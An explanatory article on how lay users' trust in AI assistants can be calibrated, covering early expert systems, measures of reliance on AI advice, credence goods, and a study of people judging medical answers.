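# Calibrating trust in general-purpose AI assistants outside the user's own expertise

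## From expert systems for specialists to assistants for everyone

A person's trust in an AI assistant is calibrated when it matches how often the assistant is right. Researchers first studied this match in plant operators and other trained staff who worked with automatic equipment. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have since brought the same problem to a much larger public. People can get a detailed answer in seconds about a rash, a letter from the landlord or a spreadsheet full of errors, and they often ask because they could not have worked it out alone. A lay user is anyone who asks about a field in which they have no training, even if they are an expert in another field, such as a surgeon with a question about a lease.

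Trust here is the attitude that the assistant will help the user reach a goal under uncertainty and risk. Reliance is acting on the assistant's answer. The two usually go together, but a patient may doubt an answer and still act on it because the clinic is closed until Monday.

An assistant is a conversational program built on a large language model, which developers train first on very large amounts of text and then to respond to requests. The same program can draft a complaint, comment on a blood test and repair code. Much of the early research on people taking advice from computers was about much narrower programs.

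### One narrow field at a time

An expert system was a program that gave advice in one field, using problem-solving rules that engineers had extracted from specialists. Witteman and Krol, in *Knowledge Based Systems*, trace the idea to the 1960s, when human experts were expensive or hard to find and technology seemed ready to replace them. Engineers also hoped the programs would reach better conclusions than the experts, since a computer does not get tired or bored. By the 1980s, expert systems were a commercial success, according to *What is an intelligent system?* (2020).

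MYCIN, a pioneering expert system, diagnosed infectious diseases and was designed for physicians to use. A rule in such a system has an "if" part and a "then" part. For example, if a bacterium has a certain shape and stains a certain way, then it probably belongs to a certain group. MYCIN gave each conclusion a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1 that indicated how strongly the evidence counted against or for it. In a formal evaluation, its advice was comparable to that of infectious-disease experts, so a narrow program could be very good at its one job.

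One could sensibly ask how good an expert system was, and at what. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) conceded that these programs generally had less breadth and flexibility than human experts, and that critics blamed them for raising unrealistic expectations. They thought it more useful to ask how well a program did on a specific set of tasks than to argue about whether it deserved the word "expert". For example, one could test MYCIN on a set of infection cases.

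### The technicians and the fault-finding system

*Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) studied technicians who used an expert system to trace equipment faults. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), a report on accidents and the people blamed for them, later described how such systems divide the work. The program runs a question-and-answer dialogue and keeps control of the problem. Its designers assume that it can reach the solution alone if given the correct data, and the human's job is to supply that data. Any thinking the technician does about the fault happens separately, in parallel with the dialogue.

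This arrangement turned out to be very brittle when complications arose. No rule may cover the fault, the technician may carry out an instruction incorrectly and enter a misleading result, or the rules may contain a bug. Somebody then has to detect the problem and recover from it, and a program that follows its rules has few means of doing so.

The technician can see the device and knows roughly how its parts produce its behaviour. An instruction to carry out a test leaves a good deal unsaid, and people fill the gaps from their understanding of what the test is for. That understanding also gives them a chance to notice when the next instruction makes no sense given the last test's result. Woods and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Smith and Goodman in which people assembling an electrical circuit made fewer errors when the instructions related the steps to the device's structure and function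 than when they listed only the steps. The experiment did not involve an expert system, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

Knowing the device did not make the decision easy, however. When the program recommended one diagnosis and the technician favoured another, the technician had to judge how much evidence justified going against the program. Woods and colleagues give a medical parallel, the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures the oxygen in a patient's blood and can be unreliable when little blood reaches the spot where it is attached. An anaesthetist who sees a reading of 80% has to decide whether the patient is in trouble or the reading is wrong.

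The technician was blamed either way. Woods and colleagues call this a double bind, in which the practitioner is responsible for the outcome while the program has effective authority over the reasoning. In hindsight, practitioners are faulted for rejecting correct advice, for following incorrect advice, and for rightly suspecting the program but then failing to solve the problem unaided. Labelling the program's output "advice" does not resolve the double bind.

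### How much must one know to catch a mistake?

Two years before the study of the technicians appeared, Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, described the same division of labour in a hypothetical computer consultant, whose user gathers data and filters out bad solutions. Designers had thought hard about the first job but had mostly neglected the second. Woods wrote that very little was known about the level of expertise a person needs to recognise wrong output or a situation beyond the machine's capabilities.

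Woods suggested some ways people might filter the machine's output. They might notice that an output looks odd for the type of problem, remember that the machine usually fails in such situations, or work out their own solution and compare. All of these draw on experience, either of the field or of the machine's record in it, and the last requires being able to solve the problem without the machine. He also worried that people who stop practising a skill would lose the expertise they need for filtering.

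In a footnote he proposed describing a user's filtering with two quantities from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well the person separates correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the response criterion is how much evidence the person wants before accepting or rejecting a solution. Somebody can become more suspicious, which shifts the criterion, without getting better at spotting errors.

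Distrusting a program without being able to tell when it is wrong can lead to worse decisions. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* demonstrates that a person working with a fallible program can easily do worse than the same person working alone, even if the program by itself does much better than the person. A made-up example shows part of the reason. Suppose the program is right in 80 cases out of 100 and its user, unaided, in 60. A user who cannot tell good advice from bad, and so follows the program in a random half of the cases, will be right in about 70, while always following it would give 80. Overriding the program helps only if the user is right more often than the program in the cases they override, and a user who reliably picks the wrong cases can end up below 60. So for someone with no idea where the program fails, the paper recommends routinely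 accepting its advice or routinely ignoring it, depending on whether the program or the person is better overall. That advice is uncomfortable for a person with a single medical answer in hand, and following it requires knowing which source is better.

### Wrong advice and inexperienced users

A few experiments came closer to the lay user's position. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) gave 84 people advice labelled as coming from either an expert system or a human adviser. Participants thought the expert system was more objective and rational than the human when both gave the same arguments. They also judged a problem to be easier when the advice carried the expert-system label and was written as if-then rules. The experiment measured beliefs, though, and people who believe computers are objective may still reject a wrong answer.

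Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, gave people wrong advice and used a theory of persuasion, the Elaboration Likelihood Model, to explain why some of them agreed with it. The theory holds that people can be persuaded either by working through an argument or by a shortcut, such as relying on the standing of whoever makes it. About half of the participants agreed with the wrong advice every time. They reported less mental effort than the others, remembered less of the material and found the cases easier, so they seem to have used the shortcut. The same pattern would be worrying in lay users, because an answer feels easy when they don't examine it. But the groups were defined by whether participants always agreed, so the comparison cannot establish that low effort caused the agreement.

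Other studies of the period also involved novices, though in a weaker sense of the word. Klein and Jiang (1999), in *User perception of expert system advice*, put novice decision makers in a constructed setting and examined whether they saw value in an expert system and viewed it favourably. This question concerned acceptance, which worried organisations that had paid for such systems, rather than the novices' ability to catch errors.

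Arnold, Clark, Collier and colleagues (2006), in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations in novice and expert judgment decisions*, compared how 64 senior and 82 junior insolvency professionals used a working expert system on a complex judgment task. Participants were more likely to follow the system's recommendation when explanations were available. Juniors made more use of explanations given before the recommendation, which covered how the pieces of information relate to each other, while seniors more often consulted those given afterwards to justify it. The more the seniors used these justifications, the more they adhered to the recommendation. Following advice more often is an improvement only when the advice is good, so the result leaves open whether the explanations helped anyone tell good recommendations from bad ones. The study's "novices" also worked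 in insolvency, unlike a shopkeeper facing bankruptcy who has no idea what a creditor may demand.

Of these studies, Dijkstra's experiment on wrong advice foreshadows the lay user's position most clearly.

### Who asks now, and about what

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published account of ordinary use. It is based on OpenAI's own records, and automated classifiers sorted samples of messages from consumer accounts so that no researcher had to read them. In July 2025 about 700 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, were using ChatGPT each week and sending some 18 billion messages. More than 70% of the messages were unrelated to paid work. Users under 26 wrote nearly half of the messages from adults whose age was known.

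Practical guidance, information seeking and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. About half of all messages asked for information or advice rather than a finished piece of work. Programming, though prominent in public discussion of these systems, accounted for only 4.2% of messages. A category combining health, fitness, beauty and self-care accounted for 5.7%, or about a billion messages a week if that share held in July 2025. The classification had no category for law, so a question about an eviction notice would fall under a broader heading such as specific information or how-to advice.

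These figures are counts by topic, so they don't show how much the people asking already knew. Some of the health messages surely came from nurses, but it would be surprising if most did, given how many people were involved and how little of the use was for work.

### Knowledge, breadth and conversation

The most obvious change is that users know less about the subject. The earlier users were not complete experts either, since a physician consulted a system like MYCIN partly because infectious disease was someone else's specialty. But the physician could examine the patient, understood the laboratory results and would probably have balked at an absurd dose. Lay users have to do the filtering that Woods described without the experience his suggested methods rely on. Someone who asked because they had no solution cannot produce one to compare with the machine's.

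The tool has also become much broader. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) observe that research on trust in automation developed around systems that perform bounded tasks with outputs that are relatively easy to measure, whereas a conversational assistant is open-ended. If the assistant carries memories from one conversation to the next, its behaviour also changes with the person using it. A technician who used one fault-finding program every week could learn which kinds of fault it usually got wrong. Somebody who asks an assistant about a recipe on Monday, a tax form on Tuesday and a swollen ankle on Thursday gets little practice in any one field, and experience with its recipe advice may not help them judge its advice about the ankle.

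Assistants also communicate differently from the older expert systems. *What is an intelligent system?* describes communication with those systems as constrained and rigid compared with natural language, and *Beyond Intelligent Interfaces* (1992) called for cooperative systems in which the user would be much more active than in classical ones such as MYCIN. Assistants largely allow this, since users can interrupt, object, or ask for the same thing in simpler words. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, see a danger in this ease of conversation. They argue that industrial operators are trained, typically know the limits of their equipment and come to trust it gradually as they see it perform, while chatbot users take fluency, politeness and apparent understanding as signs of competence. They conclude that trust in chatbots is often higher, forms faster and is less well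 calibrated. Their argument draws on earlier literature, not a new experiment, and it competes with an older explanation of excessive trust, that people expect machines hardly ever to err.

Conversational assistants also leave lay users to decide what to put in the first message without knowing which facts matter. An expert system asked rigid questions based on a specialist's rules, so it could ask a physician about a recent operation that the physician would not have thought to mention. An assistant may ask questions too, but it will usually answer whatever message it gets.

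## What it means for trust to be calibrated

How much a user trusts an assistant's answer can differ from how much they act on it, and neither shows how good the answer was. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) separate trust from action using a chain from social psychology: beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour (reliance) if circumstances allow. Trustworthiness, which is what the machine can actually do, lies outside this chain, and users know it only through beliefs that may be mistaken.

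People can trust a machine without relying on it. For example, an operator may have no time to switch on an automatic controller, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) describe the opposite case, in which a customer distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. They add that someone can generally trust an adviser but reject a particular recommendation.

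Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found both mismatches between trust and use when they interviewed eight graduate students who had compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students thought AI systems made things up and were weak at mathematics, but used them heavily. One student, who called AI "terrible at math", said it was the only option when they were stuck at 2 AM. The students also trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them questions for fear of looking incompetent. Eight interviews can't establish how common this is, but the students' reasons are ordinary.

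People probably often rely on chatbots for health questions without trusting them much, as a patient might when their clinic is closed until Monday. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a US poll, found that 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Most of them wanted quick advice, but trouble affording or getting care was also a reason, especially for younger adults.

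### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe three ways in which trust can fit a machine's capability. Calibration is how closely trust matches capability overall. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability, so it is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular part of the machine (functional specificity) or the particular moment (temporal specificity). A user with high functional specificity might trust an assistant's recipes more than its tax advice. One with high temporal specificity would reassess their trust when the developer replaces the underlying model.

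Lee and See had in mind equipment such as autopilots, which works better in some modes than in others. With an assistant, trust is most naturally assessed for each answer, so resolution means trusting correct answers more than incorrect ones.

Poorly matched trust can lead to two kinds of failure, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring it or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, often because of frequent false alarms. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is a group of paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. For single answers, the corresponding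 errors are overreliance, which is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance, which is rejecting a right one.

Overtrust makes misuse more likely, but misuse can happen without it, as when the student at 2 AM acts on a wrong answer from a system they consider bad at mathematics. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers have no agreed definition of appropriate trust and often confuse it with appropriate reliance. The review describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Whether that intervention worked depends on whether the goal was to improve trust or reliance.

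### One hundred answers

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. User A is 90% confident in every answer. User B is 97.5% confident in 80 of the answers, of which 78 (97.5%) are right, and 60% confident in the other 20, of which 12 (60%) are right. Both users are calibrated because, at each level of confidence, the percentage of answers that are right equals the user's confidence.

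Now give each user time to check 20 answers, and assume that a check always reveals whether the answer was right. B checks the 20 doubtful ones and finds 8 of the 10 errors. A has no reason to pick one answer over another, and 20 answers picked at random will contain 2 errors on average. B is left with 2 undetected errors and A with about 8. (Whether 20 checks are worth the trouble depends on what a check costs and what an error would cost.)

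The Brier score, a standard score for probability forecasts, measures the difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.0675. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the whole difference comes from B's better resolution.

Suppose a user C also gives 80 answers 97.5% and 20 answers 60%, but sorts them by a feature unrelated to correctness, such as length. On average, 90% of each group will be right, which is 72 of the 80 and 18 of the 20. C is too confident about the first group and much too doubtful about the second, and checking the second group finds only 2 errors on average. But C's average confidence is still 90%, the same as the assistant's accuracy. A researcher who compared only these two averages would conclude that all three users were equally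 well calibrated.

For lay users, resolution is the main difficulty. If somebody told A that the assistant gets about 90% of such questions right, A would be calibrated on average without learning anything about the subject, but still wouldn't know which answers were wrong. (A trustworthy figure for one's own mix of questions may also be hard to find.) The wording of the answers doesn't help much either. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) points out that language models can state fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else, and that the confidence readers infer from this language may differ from the model's own.

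B's advantage might require less knowledge than it seems to. If the 80 answers were about cooking and the 20 about tax, B would only need to know that this assistant is worse at tax. That is functional specificity, and it takes no training in tax law. But B, like A, can't tell which 12 of the 20 tax answers are right, so B gives each of them a 60% chance.

### Asking people before and after the advice

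Researchers usually measure reliance with the judge-advisor design, a procedure borrowed from studies of human advice. The judge, the person making the decision, answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer, and then answers again.

Schemmer and colleagues explain why the first answer matters. If a researcher sees only that a person's final answer agrees with the AI, the person may have relied on it or may have thought the same all along. When the shared answer is wrong, there is also an ethical difference between someone whom the AI talked into a mistake and someone who would have made it anyway. So they leave out the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree. This leaves four outcomes:

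| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

From these they calculate two shares:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

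Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

A perfect judge would score 1 on both. The two shares have to be read together, because anyone can raise one by lowering the other. Suppose a person adopts the advice in a share *s* of all disagreements, with no idea who is right. Their relative AI reliance is *s* and their relative self-reliance is 1 − *s*, so the two always add up to 1. Only a sum above 1 suggests that the person can tell good advice from bad. They might do this by spotting flaws in the advice, or by knowing which of their own first answers were likely to be wrong.

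Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the 16 reviews so that the AI was correct on half of them. In the group that saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. That seems too generous, because people switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (28.1% of cases) as when it was right (29.6%). The figures are consistent with participants mostly keeping their first answers regardless of the advice. In a second group, which also saw the words that had influenced the AI, people switched in 38.9% of cases where the AI was right and 30.6% where it was wrong, so they may have been slightly able to tell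 right advice from wrong.

Later experiments show that a gain on one measure of reliance can easily mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, so people may simply have followed the advice more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) used a single score for appropriate reliance, and adding explanations raised it by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

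*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation. It separately measures the losses caused by following recommendations too often or too rarely and those caused by failing to tell cases apart. Woods made much the same distinction between the response criterion and sensitivity.

### When the first answer is missing or a guess

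Both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures require the user to have a first answer that is right or wrong. A parent who asks whether two medicines are safe together may have no first answer for good advice to correct or bad advice to overturn, so both measures exclude the case. For a user who never has a first answer, both measures are undefined because they divide zero by zero.

An experimenter can require users to answer before they see the advice, but lay users will then often guess. Suppose a user guesses on 100 two-option questions and gets 50 right, then consults an assistant that is right on 90. If the guesses are independent of the assistant's errors, the assistant will be right on 45 of the questions the user got wrong, and wrong on 5 of the questions the user got right. A user who always follows the assistant gets 90 right answers, with a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative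 self-reliance of 0%. A user who keeps every guess has a relative self-reliance of 100% but gets only 50 right answers.

The first user's 0% is total overreliance in the technical sense, since this user accepts every wrong answer. But someone who can't tell where the assistant fails has no better policy, short of checking. The second user scores 100% by keeping five lucky guesses they had no reason to defend. The problem is worse on open questions, because a guess is hardly ever right and relative self-reliance is then calculated from almost no cases.

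This is a practical worry because people's first answers are often close to guesses. In the hotel review experiment, they were right about 55% of the time, and Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people are barely better than chance (50%) at this task. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) adapted the judge-advisor design to conversation by having participants discuss each question with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. In a pilot of its two-option questions with 90 students, average accuracy was 47%. The study also asked participants how confident they were, which helps to separate guesses from convictions. Arguments for the truth were more persuasive than arguments for a falsehood only when participants were already confident in their first answer. We would expect this if people who are guessing have little to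 test an argument against.

Most studies in the field have the same difficulty. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. In 20 of them, participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice, and in 20 the participants were lay people or crowd workers. The standard procedure therefore requires an independent judgment, and in many of the studies the people making it had no relevant expertise.

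An older and simpler measure may work better for users who had no answer before seeing the advice. It compares how often people accept right advice with how often they accept wrong advice, regardless of what they thought before. Schemmer and colleagues object that this mixes reliance with coincidental agreement, which is a fair objection for people who already had an opinion but doesn't apply to those who had no answer. If someone with no answer accepts 95% of the right advice and 90% of the wrong advice, the small gap directly indicates poor resolution.

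Asking people for their own answer first also changes how they respond to advice. Schemmer and colleagues note that people who have already worked on a problem are mentally prepared for the advice and may hold on to their own answer, which could explain why their participants switched so rarely. Most people who ask an assistant about a rash have not first written down a diagnosis, so judge-advisor experiments may underestimate how readily people accept answers in ordinary use.

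### Questionnaires and behaviour

A simpler way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale. Short questionnaires can work reasonably well. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such instruments, describes a three-item scale whose scores changed with a system's trustworthiness and predicted people's intention to rely on it. The review adds that a trust score, high or low, can't by itself establish good judgment.

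Trust scores are also poor predictors of what people do. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies of automation and found that the average correlation across people between trust and actual dependence was quite low. A more recent experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), found a moderate correlation of 0.43 between people's own reports of reliance and how often they followed the AI's advice, which leaves about four fifths of the variation in their behaviour unexplained. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 crowd workers and found that trust varied little between sources of health information. Yet only 30 of the 63 chatbot users had followed the chatbot's advice, a lower rate than for search engines or health websites.

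When trust does affect behaviour, it can lead to both better and worse decisions. In the hotel review experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to correct a wrong first answer, but also more likely to abandon a right one. The effects were small, but they are consistent with trust making people follow more advice without making them better at choosing which advice to follow.

Behavioural measures record what people did but not why. Studies of programmers, for example, often count how much AI-written code participants accept. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) rejects this count as a measure of trust, because accepting code is a behaviour and trust is an attitude. A programmer may accept a suggestion because they believe it is right, or because they are short of time and plan to test it later. Acceptance is also harder to count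 in a chat, where programmers request code in conversation rather than just accepting or refusing suggestions in the editor.

Both methods can miss the difference between users A and B. Both users would say 90% if asked how far they trust the assistant, and both will accept all 100 answers if neither has time to check anything. A researcher can detect the difference only by asking for their confidence in each answer separately, or by giving them a few checks and watching where they use them. But asking about every answer may prompt people to examine answers they would otherwise have skimmed.

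### Scoring a conversation

The usual measures of reliance on AI advice, listed by Ibrahim and colleagues, are all harder to apply when the advice is several paragraphs long. Agreement is how often a person's final answer matches the AI's, and switch fraction is how often people change their answer to the AI's. Weight of advice is how far they move towards the AI's answer on a numerical scale. For example, a person who estimates 10, hears 20 and settles on 15 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. The first two measures depend on an answer being simply right or wrong, and the third needs a number.

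Ibrahim and colleagues observe that people can rely on a word, a sentence or the general direction of an answer while rejecting other parts of it. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant about an eviction notice. The answer gives the right deadline for a reply, cites a law that does not apply, and suggests a sensible letter with one damaging admission in it. The tenant meets the deadline, ignores the law and sends the letter after deleting half of it. A single yes or no can't describe whether the tenant relied on the answer. Their reliance would look appropriate if we scored only the deadline, but might look like overreliance if we scored only the letter.

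The judge-advisor design also needs a clear separation between what the person thought and what the adviser contributed, which a long conversation doesn't provide. By the time the assistant recommends anything, it may have already influenced how the tenant understands the problem, so the tenant's "own" view may be partly the assistant's. People also use the same assistant for tax questions, poems and relationship advice, and no single standard of a good answer covers all of these. Raees and Papangelis found that existing measures come mostly from tasks with fixed right answers, and that researchers have hardly explored what should replace those measures for generated text.

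Ibrahim and colleagues suggest also recording details such as how much of the text a person adopts, whether they open the sources and what they ask next. They also propose judging reliance by its outcome. Reliance is appropriate if the person achieved what they wanted, and overreliance if they did not. Underreliance is failing without the assistant when the person could have succeeded only by relying on it.

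This definition handles partly correct answers better, because nobody has to grade each sentence. But outcomes depend on luck as well as advice. A patient can follow excellent advice and stay ill, and under this definition that would be overreliance. The definition also assumes that somebody can tell whether the goal was reached and what would have happened otherwise. If the landlord gives up, the tenant keeps the flat and never finds out whether the assistant was right about the law.

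## Answers the user cannot judge: medicine, law and programming

The tenant may keep the flat without ever learning whether the assistant was right about the law. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly using mechanics and doctors as examples. They classify goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which shoppers can inspect before paying, from experience goods, whose quality they discover only after buying or using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using them.

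Car repair is a typical credence good. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the customer can observe only whether the car still has the problem. If it does, the repair was inadequate. If it doesn't, the customer can't tell whether the car needed a new engine or just a small adjustment, and may not even know whether the mechanic fitted the part on the bill. The buyer therefore learns less from a good result than from a bad one. The same is true of much of an assistant's advice. If a rash clears a week after the user starts on a cream the assistant suggested, the cream may have worked, or the rash may have cleared on its own.

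People who can judge an expert's advice seem to get different treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a member of a physician's family to undergo one of seven major operations. Physicians may turn down operations that other patients accept, but surgeons may also be more careful with colleagues.

In the economists' models, the seller knows the right treatment and may profit by undertreating, overtreating or overcharging. An assistant seldom sells what it recommends, so this motive is usually weaker. But it may not have the right answer, and protections against dishonest sellers do little to prevent mistakes. Separating doctors from pharmacies, for example, removes the profit from needless prescriptions but doesn't correct a wrong diagnosis.

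We can now say more exactly what it is to be unable to judge an answer. It means that the user would be just as likely to accept the answer if it were wrong as if it were right:

P(accept | right) = P(accept | wrong)

In the terms of the previous section, this is zero resolution. Most real cases are a matter of degree and depend on the person and the moment. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the example of a solar eclipse forecast for Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was correct, but anybody in Santa Fe on the day will be able to tell. Goldman calls a statement esoteric for people who can't assess it from their own knowledge and exoteric for people who can, so the forecast will change from esoteric to exoteric.

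A single answer usually contains a mixture, so the economists' classes cut across medicine, law and programming:

| Field | The user can check before acting | The user may find out later | The user may never find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Whether the reply is about the symptom they described | Whether the symptom goes away | Whether it would have gone away without treatment |
| Law | Whether names and dates match the landlord's letter | Whether the landlord gives up | Whether a better argument would have won more |
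| Programming | Whether the program is meant for the task they described | Whether it crashes or gives a visibly wrong result | Whether a stranger can read the data it stores |

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman mainly asks how a novice can sensibly choose between two experts who disagree, without first becoming an expert. A juror who hears two engineers disagree about why a bridge collapsed is in this position. Goldman discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. All five are relevant to judging assistants, but some are much less useful there. A lay user also typically has only one adviser, so nobody else is present to object.

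Novices can't judge most of the premises in an expert's argument, so they can rarely tell whether it holds. Goldman thinks they can still learn something from how experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never replies, the first probably knows more. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing much. This is a serious problem when judging assistants, because they write fluently whether or not the content is true and seldom run out of replies. Users can still check the parts of an answer that they understand. An assistant that gets the date on an eviction notice wrong has probably made other mistakes, but a correct date is only weak evidence that it has the law right.

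Agreement is worth more, though only if the sources are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose a user gives a claim a 50% chance of being true and then consults a source that endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. An endorsement is four times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. If a second source agrees, the user should multiply the odds by

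P(second endorses | first endorses, claim true) ÷ P(second endorses | first endorses, claim false)

If the second source is equally good and its errors are independent of the first's, it is four times as likely to agree with the first when the claim is true as when it is false. Its agreement therefore raises the odds from 4:1 to 16:1, or about 94%. If the second source copies the first, it agrees whether or not the claim is true, and the user should stay at 80%. The same applies if it repeats the first source only 40% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

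Two assistants probably fall between these cases. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers train language models mainly on text from the web, so different models have probably learned some of the same mistakes. Assistants that search the web may also cite a page that only repeats another. Suppose the second assistant endorses 90% of the true claims that the first endorsed and 60% of the false ones. The ratio is then 1.5, so the user's confidence should rise from 80% to about 86%. A user who mistook the two for independent sources would raise it to 94%.

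Goldman sees credentials as another form of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. Language models have passed many professional exams. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, mention a study in which GPT-4 beat the pass mark on official practice material for the US medical licensing exam by more than 20 points. But a human candidate who passes has usually also spent years around patients, so a pass suggests skills the exam doesn't test, such as finding out what a frightened patient has left unsaid. A model's score is much weaker evidence of those skills.

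A human expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out, and they can matter a lot. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. With an assistant, it is harder to know whose interests to look for. Sadeddine and colleagues distinguish the developers who build a model from the providers who offer it to the public and the people who wrote the text it learned from. A bank or an insurer may offer another company's model under its own name, and every conversation starts with prewritten instructions about what kinds of answer to give. A user who asks an insurer's chatbot whether a claim is worth pursuing has an obvious reason for caution, but may not know which model is answering or what its instructions are.

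Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because novices can sometimes verify them without becoming experts. A car owner who can't explain why a repair worked can still see that the car starts. But as the economists point out about car repair, a working car doesn't show that the repair was necessary. Goldman partly allows for this by asking whether treated systems recover faster than untreated ones, but a patient with a single rash has no untreated one to compare it with. An assistant's record can also go out of date when the developer replaces the model.

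### Medicine

Shekar and colleagues tested whether lay people can tell good medical answers from bad ones. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer patients, and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, also answer them. Four physicians rated whether each of the model's answers was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), and the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. In the main experiment, 96 participants each read ten questions, each with an answer from either a doctor or the model, without knowing which.

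Participants judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. Average trustworthiness ratings on a five-point scale were 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85, respectively. Participants' stated tendency to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three groups. Shekar and colleagues emphasise that the low-accuracy answers did about as well as the doctors', but the difference between the two kinds of AI answer is better evidence of how well lay people judge accuracy. Participants accepted the better answers only eight percentage points more often than the worse ones, which is close to zero resolution.

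One reason may be that a poor answer can sound careful. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). The doctor wrote that it would not, and that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3's reply was that the surgery might help but was "not guaranteed" to. Someone who didn't know the cause could easily take this for a sensible, cautious answer. Some of the doctors' answers were also hastily typed and full of mistakes, and participants found them harder to understand.

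The accuracy labels are less reliable than they look, however. An answer counted as low accuracy if three physicians chose "maybe" and one chose "yes", so accepting it wasn't necessarily an error. Physicians also seem to have rated answers more harshly when they knew a machine had written them. Six other physicians who didn't know the sources found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors', while three of the original raters, who did know, gave the AI's answers lower ratings. If some of the answers labelled low accuracy were acceptable, participants judged better than the figures suggest. Another limitation is that participants were imagining somebody else's illness.

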